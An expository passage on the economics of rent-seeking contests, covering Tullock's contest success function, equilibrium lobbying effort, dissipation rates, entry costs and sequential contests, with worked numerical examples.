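# Rent-Seeking Contests: How Hidden Information, Taxes and Verification Change the Resources Wasted

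## What rent-seeking is and why it can waste resources

Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain a rent rather than to create something of value. In economics, a rent is a gain beyond what it takes to bring a resource into use. A taxi driver who would work for 20 an hour but earns 35 because the city issues few taxi licences collects a rent of 15 an hour. Governments are the main source of rents, through tariffs, quotas, licences and subsidies, but people also compete for privileges that governments don't grant. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, give the example of researchers competing for academic posts and space in journals. Rent-seeking matters to economists because the winner's gain is usually someone else's loss, so the time and money spent on winning may have produced nothing for society.

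Suppose two firms each want a ministry to grant them an exclusive licence to sell a product. The prize is the profit of 100 that the licence will bring its holder. Each firm hires lobbyists, writes submissions and sends its executives to the capital. Its effort is whatever it puts in that counts towards winning, and each unit of effort uses one unit of resources. This competition is a contest, which means that a rule turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning and the loser does not get its effort back.

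Suppose two firms each spend 30 lobbying for a prize of 100. The winner ends up with 70 and the loser with minus 30, so together they have 40. The other 60 is the resource cost, the value of lawyers' hours and office space that could have gone to other work. Now suppose the government taxes lobbying at 20 per cent and each firm still spends 30 on it. Each firm pays a further 6 in tax, which brings its outlay (everything it pays) to 36. Its resource cost is still 30, because the treasury receives the 6 and can spend it on something else. The tax is a transfer of purchasing power from one party to another, whereas the lawyers' hours are wasted if they produced nothing of use to anyone.

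Whether 30 is a sensible amount to spend depends on how the ministry decides. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. If the ministry gives the licence to the firm that spends more, and tosses a coin if they spend the same, two firms spending 30 each have an even chance of winning 100, so each expects to gain 50 minus 30, or 20. A firm that spent 31 instead would win for certain and gain 69, so spending 30 each is not an equilibrium. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that under this rule no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, and that the firms will choose their spending at random within a range. If the ministry ignores lobbying and always tosses a coin, both firms spend nothing. In 1980 the American economist Gordon Tullock published a model of the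 cases in between, where spending more improves a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

### The cost that the usual measure left out

Tullock came to the subject in the 1960s through a puzzle about monopoly. Economists of the time measured the harm of a monopoly by the trade it prevents. Suppose buyers take 30 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 10 to make. Competing firms would drive the price down to 10 and sell 20 units. A firm with an exclusive licence would maximise its profit by selling only 10 units at a price of 20. It would earn 100, so the licence is worth 100.

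| | Competition | Monopoly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Units sold | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Buyers' gain (the most they would have paid, less what they pay) | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Buyers and sellers together | 200 | 150 | −50 |

Buyers lose 150. Of this, 100 goes to the monopolist as profit. No one gets the other 50, which is lost because buyers no longer get ten units that they valued above the cost of making them. On the standard supply and demand diagram, the 50 is a triangle and the 100 is a rectangle. Economists called the triangle the deadweight loss and counted it as the whole social cost, because they treated the rectangle as a transfer from buyers to the seller.

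The measured triangles, however, were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States that put the loss from monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. Arnold Harberger, who made the earlier estimate in 1954, was amazed at how small it was. The estimates are small largely because a modest price rise transfers a lot of money but prevents very little trade. If the monopolist in the example could raise the price only from 10 to 11, buyers would still take 19 units, and the triangle would be 0.5, compared with a rectangle of 19.

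Harvey Leibenstein, another economist, suggested in 1966 that firms sheltered from competition become slack and let their costs rise, so that the real harm is inefficiency within the firm. Tullock did not believe that owners would forgo so much profit. He looked instead at what a firm might have spent to gain its protection. For example, a firm might stand to earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals disappeared, and be able to force them out by investing $99. If it is sure of success, it will make the investment, and accurate accounts will then show a profit of $1. Its customers still pay the full $100, but $99 of that has gone towards forcing out rivals.

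Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) makes this argument. For the two firms and their licence, it puts the harm at 110, which is the 50 of lost trade plus the 60 they spent on lobbying, while the usual measure counts only the 50. The total may be higher, because the firm that holds the licence will spend to keep it, and buyers who stand to lose 150 have a reason to spend on blocking it, if they can organise. Findlay and Wellisz, writing on tariffs, credit Tullock with the point that both supporters and opponents use up scarce resources. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), Tullock extended the argument to government redistribution, charity, bargaining and war, saying that wherever a transfer is likely, people will invest in getting it or stopping it.

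Hardly anyone noticed Tullock's 1967 paper at first. Two journals rejected it as wrong, and a third rejected it because its ideas were already well known. A new and rather obscure journal finally published it, but Tullock knew of no response. So Krueger did not cite him when she set out much the same theory and gave the activity its name in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974).

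Anne Krueger showed how competition for import licences, chiefly in India and Turkey, used up resources. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build plant they did not need. Where officials divided licences among all applicants, too many importers entered the business, each too small to be efficient. Where officials used their own judgement, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. In her formal model, people leave farming to compete for licences until the average return from importing and seeking licences falls to the farm wage, so the country grows less food while importing the same amount as before.

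This leads to Krueger's main result, that a quota does more harm than a tariff that cuts imports by the same amount, and that if people compete for the licences, the extra harm is roughly the value of the rents. The extra harm therefore depends on how intensely people compete, which Krueger admitted is hard, perhaps impossible, to observe. She measured the size of the rents but, as the economist David Henderson notes, did not estimate what share of them people used up in competing.

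Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (published in 1975), filled the gap with two explicit assumptions: anyone may compete for a monopoly, so the expected profit from trying is zero, and the cost of trying does not rise as more people try. Contestants then use up the whole prize, and the licence costs society 150, the triangle plus the entire rectangle. The two firms that spent 30 each used up much less than the whole prize. Hillman and Samet point out that connections, special knowledge or incumbency may limit a contest to a few entrants, so free entry is a doubtful assumption for many real contests.

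### Profit-seeking, bribes and theft

Pursuing profit is not wasteful in itself. In *The economic theory of rent seeking*, Tollison (2012) distinguishes rent-seeking from ordinary competition, in which firms make money by offering new products or moving resources to better uses. Under competition, a firm in the market above might spend 15 on a process that cuts its unit cost from 10 to 9. If it then supplies the whole market at just under 10, it earns about 20, for a net gain of about 5. Society also gains 5, because the product now takes fewer resources to make. If the firm had instead spent the 15 on lobbying for the licence, it might have gained far more, but society would have received no benefit to offset the 15.

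If one of the firms bribes the minister with 30 in cash, the firm is 30 poorer, the minister is 30 richer, and no lawyer's time is used up. Tollison therefore does not count a bribe as a cost of rent-seeking, and he would also deduct from the cost of a lobbyist's dinner whatever the dinner was worth to the official who ate it. He is drawing an analytical distinction, not defending bribery. But posts that attract bribes are worth competing for, and that competition may waste real resources. Krueger describes people who get extra education to qualify for government jobs, or who stay unemployed while they wait for one.

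An auction turns rent-seeking spending into a transfer if the money goes to the treasury. Posner discusses American television licences, which the regulator awarded after formal hearings to the applicant who made the best case for serving the public. Selling the licences to the highest bidder would replace the expense of the hearings with a payment. Applicants might then spend resources on rigging the auction, and Posner relies on legal penalties to deter them.

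Tullock put theft in his title because it shows the structure plainly. The stolen money is a transfer, while the burglar's tools and time and the owner's locks are waste. Hillman and Long stress that the thieves' share of this waste comes before the theft, when several of them are competing to be the one who succeeds. Posner adds the example of a thief who carries off three radios and drops one on the way out, where the broken radio corresponds to the deadweight triangle. Theft differs from rent-seeking in the usual sense because a thief has nobody to persuade, whereas the two firms are trying to influence the ministry that awards the licence.

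A lock is a sensible purchase in a town with burglars, and Tollison argues that it counts as waste only if some feasible arrangement would let people do without it. Likewise, any estimate of the waste from lobbying depends on a comparison with another feasible way of awarding the prize.

### Effort that is partly useful

A patent is a legal monopoly, so a race to win one looks like rent-seeking, but it may also produce an invention. Tullock discussed this case in an essay on the definition of rent-seeking, which opens the collection *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005). He was responding to a paper that argued that patents draw too many people into duplicate research and so make progress too fast. He answered that progress could be either too fast or too slow.

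For example, suppose a patent is worth 100 to its holder and the invention is worth 250 to society. Three laboratories each spend 30 in secret on identical work. One laboratory would have been enough, so 60 is wasted on duplication, though society still gains 160. Now suppose a single laboratory must spend 40 to complete the invention. A laboratory that expects two equal rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning the patent, so it will spend no more than about 33. None of the three completes the invention, although together they may spend 99. Posner observes that abolishing patents would not end the waste, because inventors would then spend more on keeping their discoveries secret.

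Economists have long disagreed about how much advertising is wasteful. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, recount that in 1978 Keith Cowling and Dennis Mueller estimated very high losses for the United States and Britain by counting firms' advertising as rent-seeking, and that Stephen Littlechild replied in defence of markets. Both positions look too simple, because advertising can inform buyers as well as shift customers between brands. Suppose two rival brands spend 30 each on campaigns that give buyers information worth 15 to them and otherwise only cancel each other out. The resource cost is 60, but the waste is 45. Tollison notes that firms would agree to stop "wasteful" advertising if antitrust law let them, which suggests that some of it cancels out in practice.

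As a rough test, effort that produces some benefit is still wasteful to the extent that nobody would have paid for its results if there had been no prize to win. In a case Posner describes, the American regulator held air fares above cost, and airlines competed for passengers with better service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers got some benefit from the better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the high fares.

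Tullock preferred to define rent-seeking more narrowly, as lobbying a government for privileges that make society poorer. That definition leaves out the hard cases. It seems better to subtract the useful part of the effort from the resources used, even though that part is often difficult to value.

### What the parties may not know

So far the two firms have known everything relevant, including what the licence is worth to each other, but real contestants often lack some of this information. A firm may know its own costs but have to guess whether its rival values the licence at 100 or 140, or whether the rival has a cheaper way of lobbying. How much it spends will depend on its guess.

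Whoever awards the prize, here the ministry, may also lack information. It may want the firm that would serve buyers best but not know which one that is. A detailed submission might help it choose, or might show only that one firm hired better writers. Hillman and Long see the same difficulty in academic publishing, where there is no unambiguous standard for a good paper and reviewers rely on judgement, or sometimes on friendship.

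A regulator who wants to tax or limit the spending has to find it first. Hillman and Long remark that winners tend to attribute their success to hard work and competence, and the resources used in a contest are seldom visible. Losers also do much of the spending, so an inspector who checked the books of the firm that won the licence would find only 30 of the 60 spent. Posner thought the losers' failed campaigns were the main reason the costs of monopoly had gone unnoticed for so long.

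## Tullock's contest and its equilibrium

Suppose for now that the two firms know everything relevant. Economists describe the ministry's decision with a contest success function, a rule that determines each contestant's chance of winning from everyone's efforts. Tullock wanted a rule for the cases between a coin toss and a certain win for the bigger spender.

Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, also questioned the assumption, which Posner had made explicit, that contestants use up the whole prize. He objected that the average and marginal costs of rent-seeking are not necessarily the same. A firm deciding whether to spend one more unit considers how much that unit will add to its chances of winning. If earlier units added more, the firm may stop spending while it still expects a profit.

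Under Tullock's rule, contestant i wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where xᵢ is its effort, n is the number of contestants and r is the decisiveness of the contest. If nobody makes any effort, each contestant has a chance of 1/n. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. A firm that spends 30 against a rival's 20 holds 30 of the 50 tickets, so it wins 60 per cent of the time. A higher r makes the same lead count for more:

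| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of winning for a firm that spends 30 against 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| No limit | 100% |

Economists interpret the exponent r in more than one way. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, treat it as the returns to effort. If r is above 1, a firm that outspends its rival gets a more than proportional advantage. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, treat it as a measure of how well the awarder can observe effort, so better measurement would raise r. The algebra is the same under either interpretation. It is also the same if the ministry divides the prize in proportion to pᵢ instead of picking a single winner, as long as the firms care only about their average gain.

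### Equal contestants

Let every contestant value the prize at V, and write S for the sum of the rivals' xⱼʳ. Contestant i's expected gain is its chance of winning times the prize, less its effort:

V · xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + S) − xᵢ

It cannot control S, so it should add effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly 1, which is what the unit costs. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ turns this into the condition

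V · r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · S / (xᵢʳ + S)² = 1

Since the contestants are alike, look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same effort x. Then S is (n − 1)xʳ and the bracket is nxʳ. Nearly all the powers of x cancel, which leaves

V · r(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, so x = r(n − 1)V / n²

The n contestants together spend r(n − 1)V / n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so each expects to gain V/n − x, which equals V[n − r(n − 1)] / n². Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives the same formulas and proves that the equilibrium is unique when r is no more than 1.

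For two firms, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the formula gives 25 each. To check it, hold one firm at 25 and vary the other:

| Effort against a rival's 25 | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6% | 18.6 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 30 | 54.5% | 24.5 |
| 40 | 61.5% | 21.5 |

This also shows what Tullock meant about average and marginal cost. The firm's first unit of effort gives it a 1 in 26 chance of winning, worth 3.8. The 25th unit adds only 1.02, and the 26th would add 0.98, less than the 1 it costs, so the firm stops at 25. By then it has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50, twice what it has spent.

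More contestants spend less each but more in total. With r still at 1:

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Effort also rises in proportion to r. Two firms spend 12.5 each when r is 0.5 and 37.5 each when it is 1.5. This rise has a limit because a firm can always stay out and lose nothing. Its expected gain from competing, V[n − r(n − 1)] / n², is zero or more only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. At that maximum r, the contestants together spend the whole prize and expect to gain nothing.

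### Contestants who differ

The licence may be worth more to one firm than to the other, for example because the first firm has lower production costs and would earn a larger profit. Call the two valuations V₁ and V₂ and keep r at 1. Each firm again adds effort until the last unit just pays for itself:

V₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

The two left-hand sides are equal, so V₁x₂ = V₂x₁, and the firms' efforts are in the same ratio as their valuations. Putting x₂ = x₁V₂/V₁ into the first condition gives

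x₁ = V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)² and x₂ = V₁V₂² / (V₁ + V₂)²

If the licence is worth 100 to the first firm and 50 to the second, they spend 22.2 and 11.1. The first firm wins two times in three and expects to gain 44.4, while the second expects to gain 5.6.

Both firms spend less than the 25 that each would spend if both valued the licence at 100. The second firm cuts back because it has less to win, and the first because its rival is less of a threat. When its rival spends y, a firm that values the licence at 100 does best to spend 10√y − y. That comes to 16 against a rival that spends 4, rises to 25 against one that spends 25, and falls back to 16 against one that spends 64. A firm eases off against a weak rival and partly gives up against an aggressive one, so it spends the most when the two are evenly matched.

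Total effort is 33.3, compared with 50 when both firms value the licence at 100. But one time in three the licence goes to the firm that would make less of it, and 50 of potential value is lost. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues count this misallocation, which averages 16.7 here, as part of the social cost, so the total is again 50. If the winner could resell the licence, the misallocation would disappear, but the second firm would then also compete for the chance to sell at a good price. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues cite earlier work in which this extra effort sometimes outweighs the benefit of resale.

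Corchón shows that the stronger firm expects to gain more from the contest than from a coin toss if its valuation is more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times its rival's. In this example, the first firm would expect to gain 50 without spending anything if the ministry tossed a coin, compared with 44.4 from the contest. If its rival valued the licence at 40, it would expect to gain 51 from the contest.

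With more than two unequal contestants, some may not compete. Suppose a third firm considers joining the two that spend 33.3 between them. Its first unit of spending would give it roughly a 1 in 33.3 chance of winning, so it gains by entering only if it values the licence at more than 33.3. A firm that values it at 30 stays out. According to Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, economists have used this result to explain why only a few groups lobby actively on most issues.

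A lower unit cost of effort has the same effect on behaviour as a higher valuation, because a contestant's behaviour depends on its valuation divided by its unit cost. Suppose both firms value the licence at 100, but a unit of effort costs the first firm 1 and the second firm 2. The second firm's expected gain is 100p₂ − 2x₂, which is twice 50p₂ − x₂. The same effort maximises both expressions, so the second firm acts as if the licence were worth 50 and a unit of effort cost 1. The efforts are therefore 22.2 and 11.1 again, and the first firm still wins two times in three.

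The resources used differ, however, because the second firm's 11.1 units of effort now cost it 22.2. Together the two firms use up 44.4 instead of 33.3. Counting only pages of submissions or hours of meetings would miss this difference, because each firm's effort is the same in both cases.

Suppose a ministry favours one of two identical firms, so that each unit of that firm's effort counts three times as much as a unit of its rival's. Corchón finds that the two firms still make equal efforts. Here each spends 18.75, and the favoured firm wins three times in four. The bias reduces total effort from 50 to 37.5 because it makes the contest more lopsided.

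### When small leads matter too much

Suppose r is 3 and two firms each value the licence at 100. The formula gives an effort of 75 for each firm. Each would then have an even chance of winning 100 and would expect to lose 25, so it would do better to stay out. But if one firm stays out, the other can win by spending almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return. So no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium.

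Tullock found this troubling for a long time. In *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a 2001 collection of papers on the problem, the editors Lockard and Tullock wrote that there must be a logical solution, though they did not know what it was. Game theorists had already proposed one, in which the firms choose their efforts at random. In equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its probabilities, given the other's.

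The random choices take an odd form. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proved that for any finite r above 2, two equal contestants in a symmetric equilibrium pick from an endless list of separate amounts that get closer and closer to zero, and never choose anything between them. He calculated the amounts numerically. When r is 3 and the prize is 100, a firm chooses as follows:

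| Effort | Probability |
|---|---|
| 60.1 | 79.4% |
| 14.4 | 14.4% |
| 4.7 | 3.9% |
| 1.8 or less | 2.3% |

Ewerhart explains the gaps by the disadvantage of being "halfhearted". An effort of 35, for example, is too small to do well against a rival who spends 60 and larger than necessary against one who spends 14. With these probabilities, a firm that spent 35 would lose about 2 on average, whereas it would break even with any amount in the table.

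Each firm's average effort is 50, so over many such contests the firms use up the whole prize, though in any one contest they may use up more. Both firms choose 60.1 about 63 per cent of the time, and together they then spend 120 to win 100. Neither has made a mistake, because each would have come out ahead if the other had chosen a small amount. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has only one equilibrium in random choices, which his earlier paper had left open.

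With more than two contestants, another possibility is that some stay out. If three firms compete and r is 2, above their limit of 1.5, two of them can spend 50 each while the third spends nothing. The two that spend just break even, and the third would lose money by spending any amount.

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins and everyone pays what they bid. Two firms that each value the licence at 100 then choose an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends 40 beats its rival 40 per cent of the time, so its expected winnings are 40 and it breaks even, as it would with any other amount in the range. Each firm spends 50 on average, as it did when r was 3, so together they spend the full value of the licence. Alcalde and Dahm (2010) proved in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* that a broad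 class of contest rules has an equilibrium with the same complete loss of the prize, so a result about the all-pay auction may be a fair guide to contests that are decisive but not perfectly so.

A more decisive contest is certain to draw out at least as much effort only when the contestants are evenly matched. In an all-pay auction between the firms that value the licence at 100 and 50, the second firm never spends more than 50, so the first never needs to either. The second firm stays out half the time, and the first, knowing this, spends only 25 on average. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, compare the total effort that different rules produce. For this pair, the all-pay auction yields 37.5 and the lottery 33.3. If the second firm valued the licence at only 20, the all-pay auction would yield 12 and the lottery 16.7. The lottery produces more effort whenever one valuation is more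 than about 2.4 times the other, because luck gives the weaker firm a reason to keep trying.

Mealem and Nitzan also report the stronger result that whenever two contestants' valuations differ, some value of r between 0 and 2 produces more effort than the all-pay auction. For valuations of 100 and 50, total effort is about 40 when r is 1.3. A ministry that wanted to discourage lobbying could therefore increase it by moving from an all-pay auction to a rule that leaves more to chance.

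### Reasons for using the rule, and objections to it

All these numbers depend on the form of Tullock's rule, and real ministries do not publish formulas that turn lobbying into probabilities of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) describes Tullock's rule and its generalisations as by far the most popular for contests with a finite number of contestants. This is surely partly because few other rules give such simple answers, but there are also better arguments for it.

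One argument for Tullock's rule derives it from how a contest might work. Suppose several laboratories are looking for the best design for a product, and each unit of effort produces one idea of random quality. If all ideas come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. A laboratory that produces 30 of the 50 ideas then wins 60 per cent of the time, which is Tullock's rule with r = 1. Corchón cites models of innovation tournaments and patent races that lead to versions of the rule. The argument is less convincing for a lobbying campaign, where the twentieth meeting with an official is unlikely to be as promising as the first.

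The other argument starts from properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule ought to have. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, identified a set of them that only one family of rules satisfies. Some are hard to dispute: any effort gives some chance of winning, more effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers everyone else's, and the contestants' identities don't affect their chances. The others concern smaller contests. The efforts of people who do not take part have no influence, and if someone withdraws, the chances of those who remain keep the same ratio to each other. For example, if three firms have chances of 30, 20 and 50 per cent and the third withdraws, the first two should have 60 and 40 per cent.

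Any rule that satisfies these axioms gives each effort a score and makes a contestant's chance of winning equal to its share of the total score. Skaperdas also showed that if changing the units of spending, such as from dollars to cents, leaves these chances the same, the score must be xʳ, which is Tullock's rule.

The axiom about withdrawals is the most open to doubt. Corchón gives the example of a league of three teams. Team 1 always beats team 2, team 2 always beats team 3, and team 1 is equally likely to win both its matches against team 3 or lose both. Once the points are added up, teams 1 and 2 each win the league half the time. If team 3 drops out, team 1 wins every time, so the ratio between the other two teams' chances changes. Something similar could happen at the ministry if a third applicant's plan closely resembled one of the other two, because the third applicant would draw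 most of its support from the applicant with the similar plan.

Another objection concerns the case where neither firm spends anything. Each then has an even chance of winning, but if one spends a single cent, it wins for certain. A real ministry would be unlikely to award a licence worth 100 on that basis. The jump matters to the model because it rules out an equilibrium in which both firms spend nothing.

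The jump follows from the requirement that units do not matter. Efforts of 30 and 20 give chances of 60 and 40 per cent, and so do efforts of 0.003 and 0.002. The chances stay at 60 and 40 however far the efforts shrink in that proportion, then jump to 50 and 50 at zero. Corchón notes that a rule can meet this requirement without a jump only if everyone's chances are constant, regardless of effort.

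The main alternative is to let chances depend on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio. In the version that Jack Hirshleifer proposed in 1989, the score is e^(kx), where k measures how much a given lead counts. The contrast is clearest with r = 1 and k = 0.05:

| Efforts | Leader's chance, Tullock's rule | Leader's chance, difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 100% | 62% |
| 60 and 50 | 55% | 62% |

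Skaperdas derived this rule from axioms too, including the requirement that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves their chances unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of rules that combine the two requirements.

Corchón objects that under a difference rule, the firms' chances of winning depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or cents. That seems easy to fix by converting k as well. The more important disagreement is about what should happen when both firms double their spending. Tullock's rule leaves their chances unchanged, while a difference rule raises the leader's chance.

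The choice of rule can change the prediction a great deal. With k at 0.05, two firms that each value the licence at 50 would spend nothing, because a first unit of effort would add only 0.6 to expected winnings. If one of them valued it at 100, that firm would spend 19 and win 72 per cent of the time, and its rival would still spend nothing. Under Tullock's lottery the rival would have spent 11.1. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that, under the difference rule, at most one contestant makes any effort unless luck plays only a small part. So a contest in which several firms of different strength all lobby steadily fits Tullock's rule better. A contest in which a single firm lobbies unopposed may fit the difference rule, although under Tullock's rule a rival might also spend too little to be noticed.

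Data could sometimes help decide between rules. Azrieli and Chambers study very large contests in which effort improves a contestant's performance only on average, and everyone whose performance clears a cutoff wins. They suggest research grants as a test case, because researchers could later estimate the quality of proposals from their impact and compare it with the proposals' success rates. Their approach requires that if one field of competitors is tougher than another at one level of a contestant's effort, it is tougher at every level. Grant records could show whether that is true.

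## How much of the prize is used up

The dissipation rate of a contest is its total resource cost divided by the value of the prize. Two equal firms competing for a licence worth 100 under Tullock's lottery spend 25 each, so the rate is 50 per cent. With ten firms it is 90 per cent. A rate above 100 per cent, called over-dissipation, means that the contestants together spend more than the prize is worth.

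The rate matters because rents are much easier to observe than the spending on them. If import licences are traded, their price shows what they are worth, but no accounts record the hours that executives spend in ministry waiting rooms. If contestants always used up the whole prize, an economist could infer the waste from the value of the rent and, as Hillman and Samet point out, would not need the details of anyone's spending. Posner's estimates depend on this shortcut.

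### The case for full dissipation

The argument for a rate of 100 per cent is that if a contest leaves its contestants with a profit, more people will join until the profit is gone. It has four premises: entry is free, the contestants are identical and indifferent to risk, extra effort is always as productive as the effort before it, and none of the effort benefits society.

Entry is rarely free in the literal sense. Suppose each firm must carry out a feasibility study costing F before it can lobby for the licence, and can see how many others have already done so. With r = 1, each of n entrants expects to win V/n, and spends (n − 1)V/n² on effort and F on entry. Its expected gain is

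V/n − (n − 1)V/n² − F = V/n² − F

Firms keep entering until this reaches zero, so n = √(V/F). When the licence is worth 100 and the study costs 1, ten firms enter. They spend 90 on effort and 10 on studies, and nothing is left. Other entry costs give the following results, worked here from the same formula:

| Entry cost (F) | Firms that enter | Total effort | Total entry cost | Left for the firms |
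|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

Firms make a profit in the last two rows because the number of firms must be a whole number. When the study costs 15, a third entrant would expect to win 11 more than it spent on effort, which would not cover the study.

A small number of contestants does not by itself imply little waste. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, argue that it depends on what keeps the others out. If entry is costly, the cost of entering may use up much of what the contestants save on effort. If the minister will only see two old friends, the share of the prize used up stays at 50 per cent, at least until other firms start spending money to befriend the minister too.

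The premise about productivity fails if each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, perhaps because a firm sends its best lobbyist first. Let the cost of effort x be xᵍ, with g above 1. In equilibrium the last unit of effort must again just pay for itself:

V(n − 1)/(n²x) = g·xᵍ⁻¹, so n·xᵍ/V = (n − 1)/(gn)

The left side of the second equation is the dissipation rate, a special case of a formula in *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020). With g = 2, two firms use up 25 per cent of the prize, and any number of firms use up at most 50 per cent. The effect is the same as lowering Tullock's r to 1/g.

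Cornes and Hartley show that small entry costs can lead to almost full dissipation, despite that 50 per cent ceiling. Rising costs leave each contestant with a profit, which attracts more entrants. If g is 2 and the feasibility study costs 1, 50 firms enter. They spend 49 on lobbying and 50 on studies, which uses up 99 of the prize of 100.

The ceiling also depends on a detail that nobody could measure. In a contest with many firms, each spends very little, so the rate depends on how productive the first few cents are. If a firm's score is the square root of its spending, the first cents are extremely productive and the rate approaches 50 per cent as the number of firms grows. If the score is √(x + 1) − 1, which is nearly the same curve for large amounts, the first cents are not unusually productive and the rate approaches 100 per cent.

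### Unequal and cautious contestants

Contestants can use up much less of the prize when their costs differ. If a unit of effort costs one firm 1 and its rival c, the two use up 2c/(1 + c)² of the prize, which is 44 per cent when c is 2 and 17 per cent when c is 10. Adding more weak firms hardly changes the result. If one firm pays 1 and any number of rivals pay 10, total spending never exceeds 19 per cent of the prize, and the strong firm can expect to keep at least 81 per cent after its own spending.

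If a second strong firm enters, the two strong firms together make 50 units of effort. A weak firm would then lose money on its first unit, so all the weak firms leave. As more strong firms enter, the rate rises towards 100 per cent, just as it does among equals. Cornes and Hartley prove this for any number of types, provided that there are enough contestants of the best type. Free entry therefore pushes the rate towards 100 per cent only if it is open to contestants as good as the best one already there. An incumbent with unique connections can keep most of the rent even against many challengers.

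Dislike of risk lowers the rate too, because a contestant always pays but only sometimes wins. Suppose two people compete for a prize of 100 and each values wealth by its logarithm, a common way to represent risk aversion. If each starts with 100, each spends about 22, compared with 25 for someone indifferent to risk. If each starts with 50, each spends about 18, and the rate falls to 36 per cent. The effect is probably slight for a large company with many shareholders, because the prize is a small part of each shareholder's wealth.

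The rate counts all the resources used, so it does not depend on the remaining premise, that effort is useless. That premise affects only how many of those resources count as waste.

### How a few contestants can use up the whole prize

Even two firms can use up the whole prize if the contest is decisive enough, as they do when r is 2. When the biggest spender always wins, Hillman and Samet find that the dissipation rate averages 100 per cent for any number of contestants. With three firms, each chooses its spending at random, spending 25 or less half the time and 33.3 on average. Adding firms lowers each one's average spending but leaves the average total at 100.

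A minimum outlay weakens this result slightly. If the ministry ignores any campaign that costs less than 20, and awards no licence if nobody reaches that level, each of two firms stays out 20 per cent of the time. Both stay out 4 per cent of the time, and average total spending is 96. With very many firms, average total spending falls to 80, because each firm faces many potential rivals and enters so rarely that nobody enters about 20 per cent of the time.

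The order in which contestants move may matter as much as their number. So far everyone has chosen without seeing what the others spent. Now suppose that three firms lobby one after another and each can see what has gone before. Hinnosaar (2024), in *Optimal sequential contests*, solves this problem by working backwards from the total. Set the prize at 1 and r at 1, and call the final total X. A firm that moves last after the others have spent y does best to bring the total to √y. So if the total is X, the earlier firms must have spent X². More generally, if fₜ(X) is what the firms must have spent after t moves for the total to end up at X, then

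fₜ₋₁(X) = fₜ(X) − fₜ′(X) · X(1 − X)

Starting from f₃ = X, the rule gives f₂ = X², f₁ = X²(2X − 1) and f₀ = X²(6X² − 6X + 1). Nobody has spent anything before the first move, so f₀ must be zero, and X is the largest root, 0.789. For a prize of 100, the three firms spend 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7 in that order, for a total of 78.9. They would have spent a total of 66.7 if they had moved simultaneously.

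The total rises because an early firm spends extra to discourage later firms. These firms cut back, but by less than the early firm adds. With only two firms, the order makes no difference, because a firm whose rival has spent 25 doesn't change its spending when the rival spends slightly more.

| Firms | Total effort if all move at once | Total effort if they move one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
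| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

It would take 24 firms moving at once to use up as much of the prize as the five that move in turn. An earlier version of the paper, Hinnosaar (2018), concludes that 5 to 10 contestants are enough to use up very nearly the whole prize. This would answer an old complaint about the theory, that strategic contestants use up the whole prize only if there are unrealistically many of them.

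In the model, telling firms what their rivals have spent increases the waste, so a government that wanted to minimise spending on lobbying would keep it secret rather than publish it in a register. Public registers have other purposes, such as letting voters see who has visited the ministry, and the prediction has found little support in laboratory experiments.

### What people spend in experiments

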